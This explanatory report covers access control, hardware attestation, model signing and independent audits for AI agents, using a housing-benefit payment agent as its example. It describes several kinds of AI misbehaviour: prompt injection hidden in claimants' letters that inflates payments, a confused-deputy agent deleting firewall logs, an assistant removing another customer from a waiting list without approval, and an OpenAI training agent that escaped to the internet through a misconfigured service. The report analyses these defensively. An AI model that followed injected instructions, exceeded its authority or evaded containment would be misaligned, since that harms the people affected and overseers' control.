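| Claimants' files | Read and edit the files of her own 60 claimants | Read any housing file | Read and edit HB-20418 | Read HB-20418 |

The caseworker can edit the file herself but not through the agent, which is read-only. She also cannot use the agent's wider access to look up her neighbour. Otsuka and colleagues describe a related principle, scope attenuation, in which each delegation can narrow permissions but never widen them, so a sub-agent can never do more than the agent that called it.

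The task limit is useful only if the agent cannot set it, so the authorisation server should take the 840-euro figure from the calculator. An upper limit also cannot catch an underpayment, so a payment of 480 euros would have passed.

Limits on single payments do not cap the agent's daily spending, so the payment service must also keep a running total and refuse to pay the same claim twice. Permissions on individual records have a similar problem. A user might be allowed to see several records separately but not the information revealed when an agent combines them, and Booth and colleagues ask how access rules should handle this.

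### Access at different layers

| Resource | Suitable rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | An administrator gets access to one machine for one hour, for a named repair | She can often read everything on the machine, including other programs' tokens |
| Training data | A training job can read one approved version and cannot edit it | Ending access later does not remove what the model has learned |
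| Model weights | The inference service can read them, and only the release process can replace them | The service needs the whole model, so it cannot work with partial access |
| Prompts and settings | One person proposes a change and another approves it | Editing a sentence can change the agent's behaviour as much as new code |
| Tools | The agent can use one tool for one claim | Many tools may sit behind a single login |

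Short-lived credentials do least to protect model weights, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once. At 10 gigabits per second, a 500-gigabyte model takes less than seven minutes to copy. If a company limited outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than four and a half days, which would give somebody a chance to notice.

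Tools have the opposite problem, because fine-grained permissions are possible but often missing. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which uses OAuth for authorisation. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that logs in to an MCP server can access every tool on it, with no separate check for each. An agency that put the payment tool on the same server as a document search tool could lose much of the protection its tokens provide. It would be safer for the payment service to check token 4 itself.

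### What the joint guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is more demanding than NIST's concept paper. The agencies want every agent to have its own keys or certificates and be listed in a registry, and they want systems to refuse unlisted agents. Credentials should expire when the job is done. A central policy decision point should check identity and permission for each request, and agents should supply fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call.

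The agencies also want to stop agents from changing their own privileges, and from delegating authority without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. No agent should take a high-impact action without prior approval.

An invented example in the guidance shows why permission checks at start-up are not enough. A customer support agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions after an attacker has compromised its scheduling tool. The attacker uses the agent to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A system that followed the agencies' advice would have checked each of those requests again.

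The agencies recommend mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates, but contrary to their claim, it does not ensure non-repudiation. TLS protects messages with keys that both ends share, so a recording of the connection cannot prove to an outsider which side wrote a message. Proving authorship would require signed requests.

More importantly for the benefits agency, the guidance says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Housing claims contain personal financial details, and an underpaid tenant could lose her home. An agency that followed this advice strictly would not let an agent pay claims on its own, but could let it prepare each payment for the caseworker to approve.

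### Delegation between organisations

The agency's authorisation server issued all four tokens, so it can verify the whole chain. Verification is harder when a chain extends beyond the agency. Suppose the housing agent sends the tax authority's agent a request to confirm a claimant's income, and that agent queries one at a payroll company. The payroll company receives a request from the tax authority, but it may have no way to check that a housing caseworker started the chain or that she had permission to see the income figure.

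Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove, three or four steps down a delegation chain, which person had authorised which agent to do what. No widely used token format supports a verifiable chain. Organisations name their permissions differently, so software cannot automatically check whether one step granted more than the previous step allowed. No standard makes the three organisations' logs consistent enough to join. In the Gravitee poll, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communications between agents.

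Otsuka and colleagues identify delegation as one of five gaps. Another is that no credential can show whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or an attacker has hijacked it. Agents are also easy to copy, so hundreds of instances could present the same identity. Many organisations cannot see all the agents they are supposed to govern, and nobody has good figures for what constant verification would cost across a large fleet.

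The survey concludes that more engineering alone will not close any of these gaps. That is plausible for hijacked reasoning but probably too pessimistic for delegation, where much of what is missing is a common format and agreements to use it. The Internet Engineering Task Force has a draft called AIMS that combines SPIFFE, OAuth and related standards for agents. It was an individual submission in April, but by December the task force's working group on workload identity had taken it up, according to *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026). The field is crowded, though, and Flanagan notes that two independent proposals for agent authorisation are both called AAuth.

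Until a standard is ready, the three organisations could agree on names for their permissions and pass the delegation number, D-311, with each request. The payroll company would still have to trust the tax authority that the delegation is valid, but an investigator could use the number to find the caseworker's original grant.

### What short lifetimes, narrow permissions and approvals cost

If a thief stole both a general payment token and its key, a five-minute lifetime would limit the damage to about five payments at the agent's usual rate of 60 an hour, even if nobody noticed the theft or revoked anything. However, the issuer must always be available. If it fails, the agent stops within minutes, and a two-hour outage would delay about 120 claims. The central policy decision point must also stay up.

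An agency would do better to run the token issuer at two sites and give caseworkers a separate way to pay urgent claims than to extend old tokens during an outage. Extending them would give a thief with a stolen token a reason to cause an outage. Longer token lifetimes are easier to justify for low-risk tasks, such as reading the rate table.

Narrow permissions take work to maintain. Ten agents with 30 tools and five possible actions on each tool would require 1,500 decisions, before anyone considered individual claims. Attribute-based rules reduce that number but depend on accurate records. If the case system still lists a claim under someone who has left, the rule will produce the wrong result. The OpenID Foundation (2026) also warns that users and agents expect finer control than most organisations' identity systems yet provide. If rules are too strict, staff whose agents keep getting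 blocked may switch to unapproved ones that nobody monitors. Detailed rules would probably be most useful to the agency for payments and edits.

Human approval is the slowest control. At two minutes a claim, reviewing 60 claims an hour would occupy two caseworkers full-time, and they would get worse at it. NIST warns that agents that ask for approval too often train people to click "allow", and compares this with attacks that send someone login prompts until she approves one without thinking. If the agency sent only one claim in 20 for approval, such as those with a new bank account, the work would fall to six minutes an hour. The approval screen should take the payee and amount from the payment service, because a misled agent could write a reassuring summary of a bad payment.

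### Valid permission and a misled agent

A misled agent can still pass every one of these checks, as in the case of the misdirected 900 euros. But the intersection rule helps when the person giving the misleading instruction lacks authority for the requested action. In another of the joint guidance's examples, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has broad write access, so it deletes the logs. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using authority they don't have. The intersection rule would have blocked the deletion, because the insider had no right to delete logs.

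It offers less protection against instructions hidden in a claimant's letter, because the agent reads the letter while acting for the caseworker. If the agent followed a hidden instruction to record a higher rent, the calculator would raise the payment from 840 to 960 euros, and the authorisation server would issue valid tokens for the new amount. SPIFFE would correctly identify the agent, DPoP would confirm that the sub-agent held the right key, and the payment would still be below the agent's limit.

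Tighter permissions cannot fully solve this, because the agency uses an agent for tasks where the answer is not known in advance. If the payment service already had the correct rent on record, it could reject any other figure, but then the agency would not need an agent to read the letter. The agency can still lock the details it does know, such as the bank account. If the payment service always took the account from a verified record, a hidden instruction could inflate the payment but could not send it to a stranger.

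Agents can also misuse valid access when no attacker is involved. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it.

Access rules can depend on where information came from. Booth and colleagues include data-flow tracking among their project's areas of interest, and the agency could require approval for any payment that depended on a figure from a letter. It could also separate agents that read from agents that act, as the joint guidance suggests. The reading agent would have no tools and could pass on only fixed fields, such as the rent and the date. A hidden instruction could no longer reach the payment tool directly, but it could still put a false number in the rent field,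 so someone would have to check that number against the tenancy agreement.

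## Using hardware to prove what software and which model are running

The agency could adopt all of these access rules and still have no proof that the model company ran the model it promised. The audit of Llama endpoints showed that a hosted model can differ from the published one without customers noticing. A log entry naming "vendor-model-4.2" only records the company's own claim, which witnesses do not check. A model card doesn't help either, because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, nothing cryptographic connects the card to the model in use.

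Promises about privacy are just as hard to check. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 announcement of its cloud AI service, notes that a provider may promise not to log user data and then start logging it by accident in a new release, and outsiders could not tell. Administrators fixing an outage often have access that overrides the normal rules. During ordinary inference, the prompts, answers and weights sit unencrypted in the host's memory, where anyone who controls the host can read them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

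Some chips can supply better evidence by signing a statement about the software they have loaded, using a key that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to extract. The agency then relies on the chip maker instead of the company whose conduct is in doubt.

### From the chip to the model file

The chain starts with a secret that the chip maker builds into the processor, and a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it and adds the result to a register in the hardware:

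new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component))

This is called measured boot. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every component and their order. It is calculated in the same way as a hash chain, except that the operator cannot go back and recompute it. Measured boot only records what started, while a separate mechanism, secure boot, prevents software without an approved signature from starting.

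The software that handles sensitive data runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. Intel's version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with keys the host never has, and detects attempts to tamper with that memory.

| Step | Check | What a failed check could reveal in the benefit case |
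|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | Did the chip maker certify this key? | An ordinary computer posing as a protected one |
| Firmware and startup software | Do the hashes in the register match approved versions? | Old firmware with a known flaw |
| TEE | Does the virtual machine's initial content match an approved image? | An altered operating system |
| Inference software | Does the program's hash match the approved release? | A version that keeps copies of claimants' letters |
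| Model file | Does the hash of the weights match the approved model? | A cheaper or altered model |

Checking the model is not automatic. The processor measures what the virtual machine starts with, but hundreds of gigabytes of weights usually arrive from storage later. The inference software has to hash them itself, then either add the result to a register or refuse to load any model except the approved one. If its developers leave out this step, the agency gets proof that the right program is running, but not of which model it is using.

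### Signing a model

Someone also has to establish which weights are the right ones. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool for signing models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains the tool, and its developers came from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

A model normally consists of several files. The tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The organisation that trained the model would usually sign it because, as OpenSSF notes, a different team generally puts the model into service. Before loading the model, the inference service checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. At two gigabytes a second, hashing a 500-gigabyte model takes just over four minutes, so the service would do this when it starts rather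 than for each request.

Sigstore, a free signing service for software, avoids the need for a signing key that lasts for years and is therefore worth stealing. The signer logs in with an existing account through OpenID Connect, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The tool signs the manifest, records the signature in a public append-only log and discards the key. Anyone verifying the model later can check that the log entry dates from those ten minutes.

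The verifier must also supply the identity and login provider she expects, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. Otherwise she could accept a malicious model, since anybody with an account can produce a valid signature on one. The model company can also watch the public log for signatures that somebody else has made in its name. Organisations that prefer not to use Sigstore can sign with their own certificates or keys in the same format.

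OpenSSF has since published that format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing, which it calls ready for adoption. The software had reached *model-signing 1.1.1* by May 2026. HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, reports that two large model libraries, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, are "actively adopting" it, but it is unclear from that phrase how many models are signed. The number of deployers who check signatures matters more. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the hash exposes tampering at the point of verification, so signing does not protect deployers who skip that check.

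### Asking a distant machine for evidence

The benefits agency never handles the model files, so it cannot verify them itself. It needs remote attestation, an exchange between three parties. The prover is the machine being checked, here the model company's inference server. The verifier evaluates the prover's evidence. The relying party, here the agency's agent, decides whether to send the claimant's data.

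1. The agent generates a fresh random value, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The server creates a key pair inside its TEE and passes the nonce and a hash of the new public key to the hardware.
3. The hardware signs a report with its attestation key, K: report = Sign_K(measurements ‖ nonce ‖ H(public key)).
4. The verifier checks that the chip maker certified K, that the measurements match approved values and that the nonce is the one the agent sent. It then signs its verdict.
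5. The agent checks the verdict and encrypts the claim so that only the holder of the server's new private key can read it.

Without the nonce, a server running altered software could replay a report from last month, when it was still running the approved version. A dishonest server could also forward the agent's nonce to a genuine machine and return that machine's report as its own. But the agent would then encrypt the claim with the genuine machine's public key, so the dishonest server could not decrypt it.

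Google Cloud offers a verification service that gathers evidence, compares it with endorsed values and issues signed claims. Russinovich (2026), of Microsoft, describes a key store that releases secrets only to a TEE whose attestation result satisfies a policy. The model company could use this to keep its weights encrypted until an approved server requested them.

If the agency used the cloud company's own verifier, it would still be relying on the company to confirm that its machines are genuine. The agency could run a verifier itself, but it would need the approved measurements for every release. If the model company sent the new measurements a day after updating its software, the agent would stop working for that day.

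Attestation at the start of a connection also doesn't give the investigator enough evidence about a particular answer. To provide that evidence, the server would have to sign each response, together with the request number and the model's hash, using the key named in its attestation report. If the agency stored the report and the signed response for request 7,001, she could check months later which model had produced the 480-euro figure, or rule out the model as its source.

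### Extending the protection to GPUs

Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which a protected area on the main processor does not cover by itself. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to them. Asad and Grunseid describe how the GPU starts in a confidential state and encrypts its connections to the main processor and to any other GPUs. The verifier receives two reports, one from Intel's hardware about the virtual machine and one from NVIDIA's about the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after the evidence passes. Confidential computing is also spreading to other AI chips. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on the first confidential version of Google's own AI processor, the TPU.

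Published measurements of how much encryption slows the system differ widely. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's Anonym, tested two models on one H100 GPU in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) also used one H100 in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, but repeatedly swapped models in and out of its memory. Asad and Grunseid used up to eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs.

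| Test | Effect of turning on confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | First word of the answer takes 22–28% longer; throughput falls by 15.0–17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, one H100, swapping models | Throughput falls by 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200s with tuned software | Throughput falls by about 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200s with standard software | Penalty of 30–40% |
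| Asad and Grunseid, training on eight B200s | Penalty of 10–13% |

The first two throughput figures are lower than the published 17.7% and 21.1% because Wang and colleagues divide the gap by the confidential result, which makes the loss look larger. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues use the same baseline when they report that ordinary mode was 45–70% faster.

The slowdown from confidential mode varies mainly with how often data and instructions cross an encrypted link, since the calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction the main processor submits to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with 181 submissions for each step of text generation, a step took 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one batch, the slowdown fell to 4%. Swapping models is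 also slow, because all the weights have to cross the encrypted link each time.

The low figures therefore seem achievable, but only if the operator tunes the software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they did not measure how long attestation itself takes. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot turned off, so their setup may have lacked protections that an agency would want. These delays would hardly affect an agent settling 60 claims an hour. But the model company has to serve all its customers at once, and Wang and colleagues suggest that operators of similar systems start by reserving 15–25% extra capacity.

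### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses these techniques at large scale in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The service originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips.

When a phone needs the service, a load balancer offers it a small group of servers. The load balancer cannot identify the user, because a relay run by another company hides the phone's network address and a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without revealing who sent it. An attacker who had taken over one server would therefore struggle to steer a particular person's requests to it. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares the server's attested measurements with a public, append-only log of PCC software. It encrypts the request only for servers that match.

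The server deletes the user's data after answering. It has no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and only approved types of logs and metrics can leave it. It encrypts its storage with keys that it discards at each restart. To protect the hardware, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors later checks. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of the controls for bringing servers into service.

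Apple promised to publish the software images within 90 days of their appearance in the log, or sooner if the relevant updates came out first. A phone may therefore send data to a server whose software nobody outside Apple has yet inspected. Because of the log, Apple cannot later deny having run the software, which should discourage misconduct but does not prevent it.

A more basic criticism, made in Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), is that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. When one company makes the chip, writes the software and certifies the server, the user still has to trust that company. Apple partly addressed this in June 2026, when it extended PCC to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the attestation of any component that could leak user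 data now depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps a verifiable ledger of all the Google machines in the service. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google have also built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple still approves every PCC release, and it planned to phase in the full protections on Google's machines over the summer.

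The benefits agency could check what software is running before it sends a request, as in PCC, but it could not copy the whole design. PCC erases requests and separates them from users, whereas an investigator needs to know what the agent sent about claim HB-20418. The agency would have to keep that record itself.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three defeated the protection of data in memory. The damage to attestation was more serious because outsiders rely on attestation as evidence. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel TDX report containing meaningless measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek reports that they also broke attestation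 for NVIDIA's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the confidential virtual machine on the main processor.

TEE.fail requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system, so an attacker cannot carry it out purely over the internet. The chip makers responded that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks are out of scope, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) AMD says it plans no mitigations. Nvidia takes the same position on physical attacks, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers confirmed no software or firmware update can fix the flaw in the case of Battering RAM.

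In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), on his blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier objected that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to address. His objection is a good one when customers buy the technology because they distrust the owner of the building. But attestation still hinders remote intruders and administrators who cannot touch the hardware, and it can expose a careless change of model.

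In the benefit case, the model company rents its servers and cannot open them, but a report could still be forged without the cloud company's help. Someone who extracted an attestation key from any genuine machine could use it to sign false reports about software running elsewhere. The agency's verifier should therefore also check that the key belongs to a server on the cloud company's list. Apple's ledger of Google machines could support this kind of check. The agency would then depend on the cloud company to keep an accurate list and guard its machine halls, so the door records at the facility layer would become part of the evidence about the model.

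### Approved code can still behave badly

A matching measurement shows which software a machine loaded, but not whether that software has flaws. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* disclosed a flaw in PCC's code for which Apple had paid a researcher $150,000. Comparing hashes cannot reveal such a flaw, because the faulty release matches its own log entry. An attacker who exploits the flaw after startup may also change what the program does without changing the recorded measurement.

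Otsuka and colleagues argue that verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave, because the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. A company that trained its model on poisoned data could still sign the model, load it into a TEE and pass every check.

Attestation could still have caught one possible cause of the 480-euro payment, a switch to last year's rate table. If the agency had run its agent in a TEE and measured the rate table along with the software, the hash would not have matched the approved one, and the payment system could have refused to pay. The same check would not catch an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter, because each letter is new and the agency has no approved hash to compare it with.

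## Having independent assessors check the whole system

Attestation reports, witnessed logs and short-lived credentials supply evidence, but somebody has to choose which evidence to collect and judge whether it is enough. In the benefit case, the organisations making those choices are also the ones that might be at fault. The agency decides which events its agent logs, it stores the entries, and it would write the report on the 480-euro payment. Even an honest agency could miss its own mistake, because its managers might ask the official who exempted the backup copy from updates whether the exemption mattered.

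Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI developers' checks on themselves fall short because developers cannot foresee every risk of what they build and have to judge whether a product is safe enough while competing to release it. Publishing more information helps only up to a point, because many security details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. An outside assessor can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion. There is some direct evidence that outsiders find real faults. The UK and US government AI institutes tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

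Assessors without inside access can do much less. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. Readers can learn from this what each company has promised, but not whether it kept the promise.

### From scope to opinion

Suppose the agency hires an assessor to examine its housing agent for the first half of the year. They first agree on the scope (the systems, the period and any exclusions) and the criteria, which could be selected controls from NIST's catalogue. Brundage and colleagues recommend that assessors also fix their tests and pass marks before seeing any results, as scientists do when they preregister a study.

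The assessor then checks whether each control would do its job if it worked as designed, and whether it did work throughout the period. For the second check, she might test whether every payment has a log entry with a valid delegation. She should draw her sample from the bank statement and look for the matching log entries, because a sample drawn from the log would miss any payment that nobody logged. A second sample, drawn from the log and checked against the bank statement, would catch false entries, such as a record of 840 euros for a payment of 480.

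The size of the sample determines what she can find. If a share *p* of payments have a fault, a random sample of *n* payments contains at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the agent's 12,000 payments lacked a valid delegation, a sample of 60 would have about a 45% chance of including one. The assessor would need to sample about 300 for a 95% chance. But if only one of the 12,000 payments were fraudulent, a sample of 300 would miss it 97.5% of the time. Sampling is much better at finding widespread carelessness than a rare deliberate act. With structured logs, software could compare all 12,000 payments with the bank statement and leave her to investigate the mismatches.

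The assessor should also try to break the system, for example by hiding instructions in test letters. Assessors need some freedom to choose these tests, because a fixed checklist covers only the failures its writers thought of.

Before the assessor finishes, the agency gets a chance to correct factual errors in her draft, and she records any objections. Her opinion may be clean, clean except for a stated problem, or adverse, and she can decline to give one if she lacks evidence. If the agency refuses access to its logs without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want her to count the refusal against the agency.

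Opinions also differ in strength. Under limited assurance, the assessor reports only that she found nothing to suggest a failure. Reasonable assurance requires more work and lets her state that the controls met the criteria. Neither is a guarantee, although the public often mistakes a clean opinion for one. Financial auditors call this the expectations gap.

### Certificates, reports and authorisations

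A supplier that describes its service as "independently assessed" could mean several different things.

| | What the assessor examines | Result and period | What the benefits agency could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI: policies, responsibilities, risk reviews, corrections | A certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks | Whether the model company has a process for dealing with errors |
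| SOC 2 report | A service's controls for security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | An accounting firm's opinion, for one date (Type 1) or a period of months (Type 2) | Whether the model company's access controls worked in March |
| FedRAMP authorisation | A cloud service's controls, against US federal requirements | A government decision to accept the remaining risk, followed by monitoring | Whether the cloud company satisfied a demanding public customer |
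| Audit of a frontier developer | The developer's claims about safety and security, and its actual practices | An opinion at a stated level of assurance | Whether the model company's claims about its model are credible |

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the easiest of these to misinterpret. It covers the management system, so a company could hold one while its model regularly misread rent figures, provided the company had a working process for finding and correcting such errors. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to risk as "informed by" standards including ISO 42001, but a customer can't tell from that phrase whether an outside body has certified anything.

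A Type 2 SOC 2 report is more useful to an investigator because it lists the auditor's tests and their results, including failures that did not change the overall opinion. But suppliers usually share these reports only under a confidentiality agreement, so the claimant would probably never see one. Unlike the other three, FedRAMP makes a public official responsible for accepting the risk and lets other agencies reuse the evidence. It assesses a cloud service's security and would not establish that an AI model's answers were correct.

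Conventional security assessments are well established, and some leading AI developers already commission them. According to Brundage and colleagues, assessments of dangers specific to AI, such as theft of weights or attacks on the model itself, are far less developed. A good SOC 2 report from the model company would therefore give the agency little evidence about how the model responds to a hostile letter.

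### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for auditing frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. At higher levels, the auditor accepts less without verification.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What the auditor could detect | What she could miss |
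|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | API access to several versions of a system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; safety documents; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
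| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, training data, relevant internal messages, any decision or process; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

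The cost figures are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought both might become possible during 2027 with heavy investment. AAL-4 also depends on the hardware evidence that TEE.fail forged, which is one reason it includes destructive tests on sample chips. The exception for cryptography looks more likely to matter since Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed new weaknesses in December.

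The main danger at the lower levels is what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part properly and draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. The auditor might test a developer's flagship model while its customers use a cheaper variant, or test settings that the company changes a week later. A model that is safe in a chat window may be unsafe once it has tools. A company may also protect its API well but its weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

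To avoid these errors, auditors at higher levels also examine how the company makes decisions and uses its computing hardware. If the company's chips could have done 100 units of work in a year but its records account for only 80, an auditor would want to know whether the remaining capacity was idle or used to train an undisclosed model, which they could not learn by testing the released model.

Developers have started to allow closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces a pilot in which four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate the company's safeguards, monitoring and model alignment. The protocols cover a secure on-site workplace, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Several of these arrangements resemble AAL-2. Staff from three of the four groups also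 co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. The people best qualified to design such audits are often those who would carry them out, so they stand to gain from greater demand for audits, even if their arguments are sound.

The AALs do not cover organisations like the benefits agency, which use a model that somebody else developed. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such an organisation is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined the underlying model. This requirement seems right for claims about how the agent will read an unusual letter, but too strict for the payment limit. If the payment service refuses anything above 1,000 euros whatever the agent requests, an assessor can confirm this without knowing how the model company trained its model.

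### A safety case for the benefits agent

Unlike a list of controls, a safety case is meant to explain why the controls would be sufficient together. It states a claim about a system, gives an argument for the claim and supports each step with evidence. Engineers use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's.

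OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers material someone could use to build such a case: the model's alignment, its isolation from other systems, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, adds that a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

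In September, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that. The incident would have disproved a claim that the training environment had no route to the internet, but supported a more modest claim that monitoring would detect an escape quickly. The weak point was the time people took to act. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring now alerts security staff and stops the job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop still depends on monitoring detecting the escape, which took up to 15 minutes in September.

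For the benefits agent, the main claim might be that, with its approved settings, the agent pays the wrong amount on no more than one benefits claim in 1,000 and never pays a stranger. The supporting claims and their evidence would come from all seven layers.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Layer that supplies it | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network fault does not change which documents the agent reads | Results of a test that cuts the main connection | Facility | A waiver that leaves the backup copy out of date |
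| The machine runs approved software | Attestation report, checked against the cloud company's list of servers | Hardware | A key that someone extracted from a genuine chip |
| Nobody has changed the approved settings | Configuration log, compared with the release approval | Platform | An administrator who can edit the log |
| The agent uses this year's rates | Hash of the rate table and the official's signature | Data | An official who signed the wrong table |
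| The model is the version that the agency tested | Signed list of the hashes of the model's files | Model | An inference service that never checks the signature |
| That model produced this answer | Signed response with the request number | Inference service | A response that the agency failed to store |
| The agent calculates ordinary claims correctly | 3,000 past claims, rerun without a wrong amount | Applications and agents | A new type of claim |
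| No payment can go to a stranger | Test letters with hidden instructions; the payment service's rule on bank accounts | Applications and agents | A false account number in the verified record |

The figure of 3,000 comes from the sampling formula. An agent with a true error rate of one in 1,000 would get about 3,000 randomly sampled claims all correct only 5% of the time. A run of 3,000 correct claims is therefore reasonable evidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, as long as future claims resemble past ones. A run of 100 correct claims would be compatible with an error rate of almost 3%.

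The assumption that future claims will resemble past ones fails when attackers write letters to suit their purpose. Even with the bank account locked, a hidden instruction in a letter could raise the rent figure and so the payment. Nothing in the table rules this out, so the main claim goes further than the evidence. The agency could limit the main claim to letters without deliberate deception, or have a caseworker check rents against tenancy agreements and add the results as evidence. The main benefit of writing a safety case is that it exposes unsupported steps like this one.

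The first row would have been the useful one in March. An engineer testing the network connection would normally check that the agent kept working after the switch. An assessor working from the safety case would also check which rate table the agent was reading, and could have found the outdated copy before the claimant lost 360 euros.

### Where one report stops and the next begins

That evidence is hard to assemble because each supplier commissions its own assessment. SOC 2 allows a supplier to leave its subcontractors' controls out of the report, which accountants call the carve-out method. The supplier can also list controls in the report that it assumes its customers have in place. Both practices are sensible because the model company's auditor cannot inspect every data centre or customer, but they can leave gaps in the evidence.

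In the benefit case, the cloud company's assessor might confirm that the backup system takes over after a fault, but assume that customers keep their backup documents current. The model company's assessor would exclude both the cloud and the agency's documents. The agency's assessor might assume that the cloud report covers the documents. All three opinions could be clean and accurate even though no assessor had checked the backup rate table.

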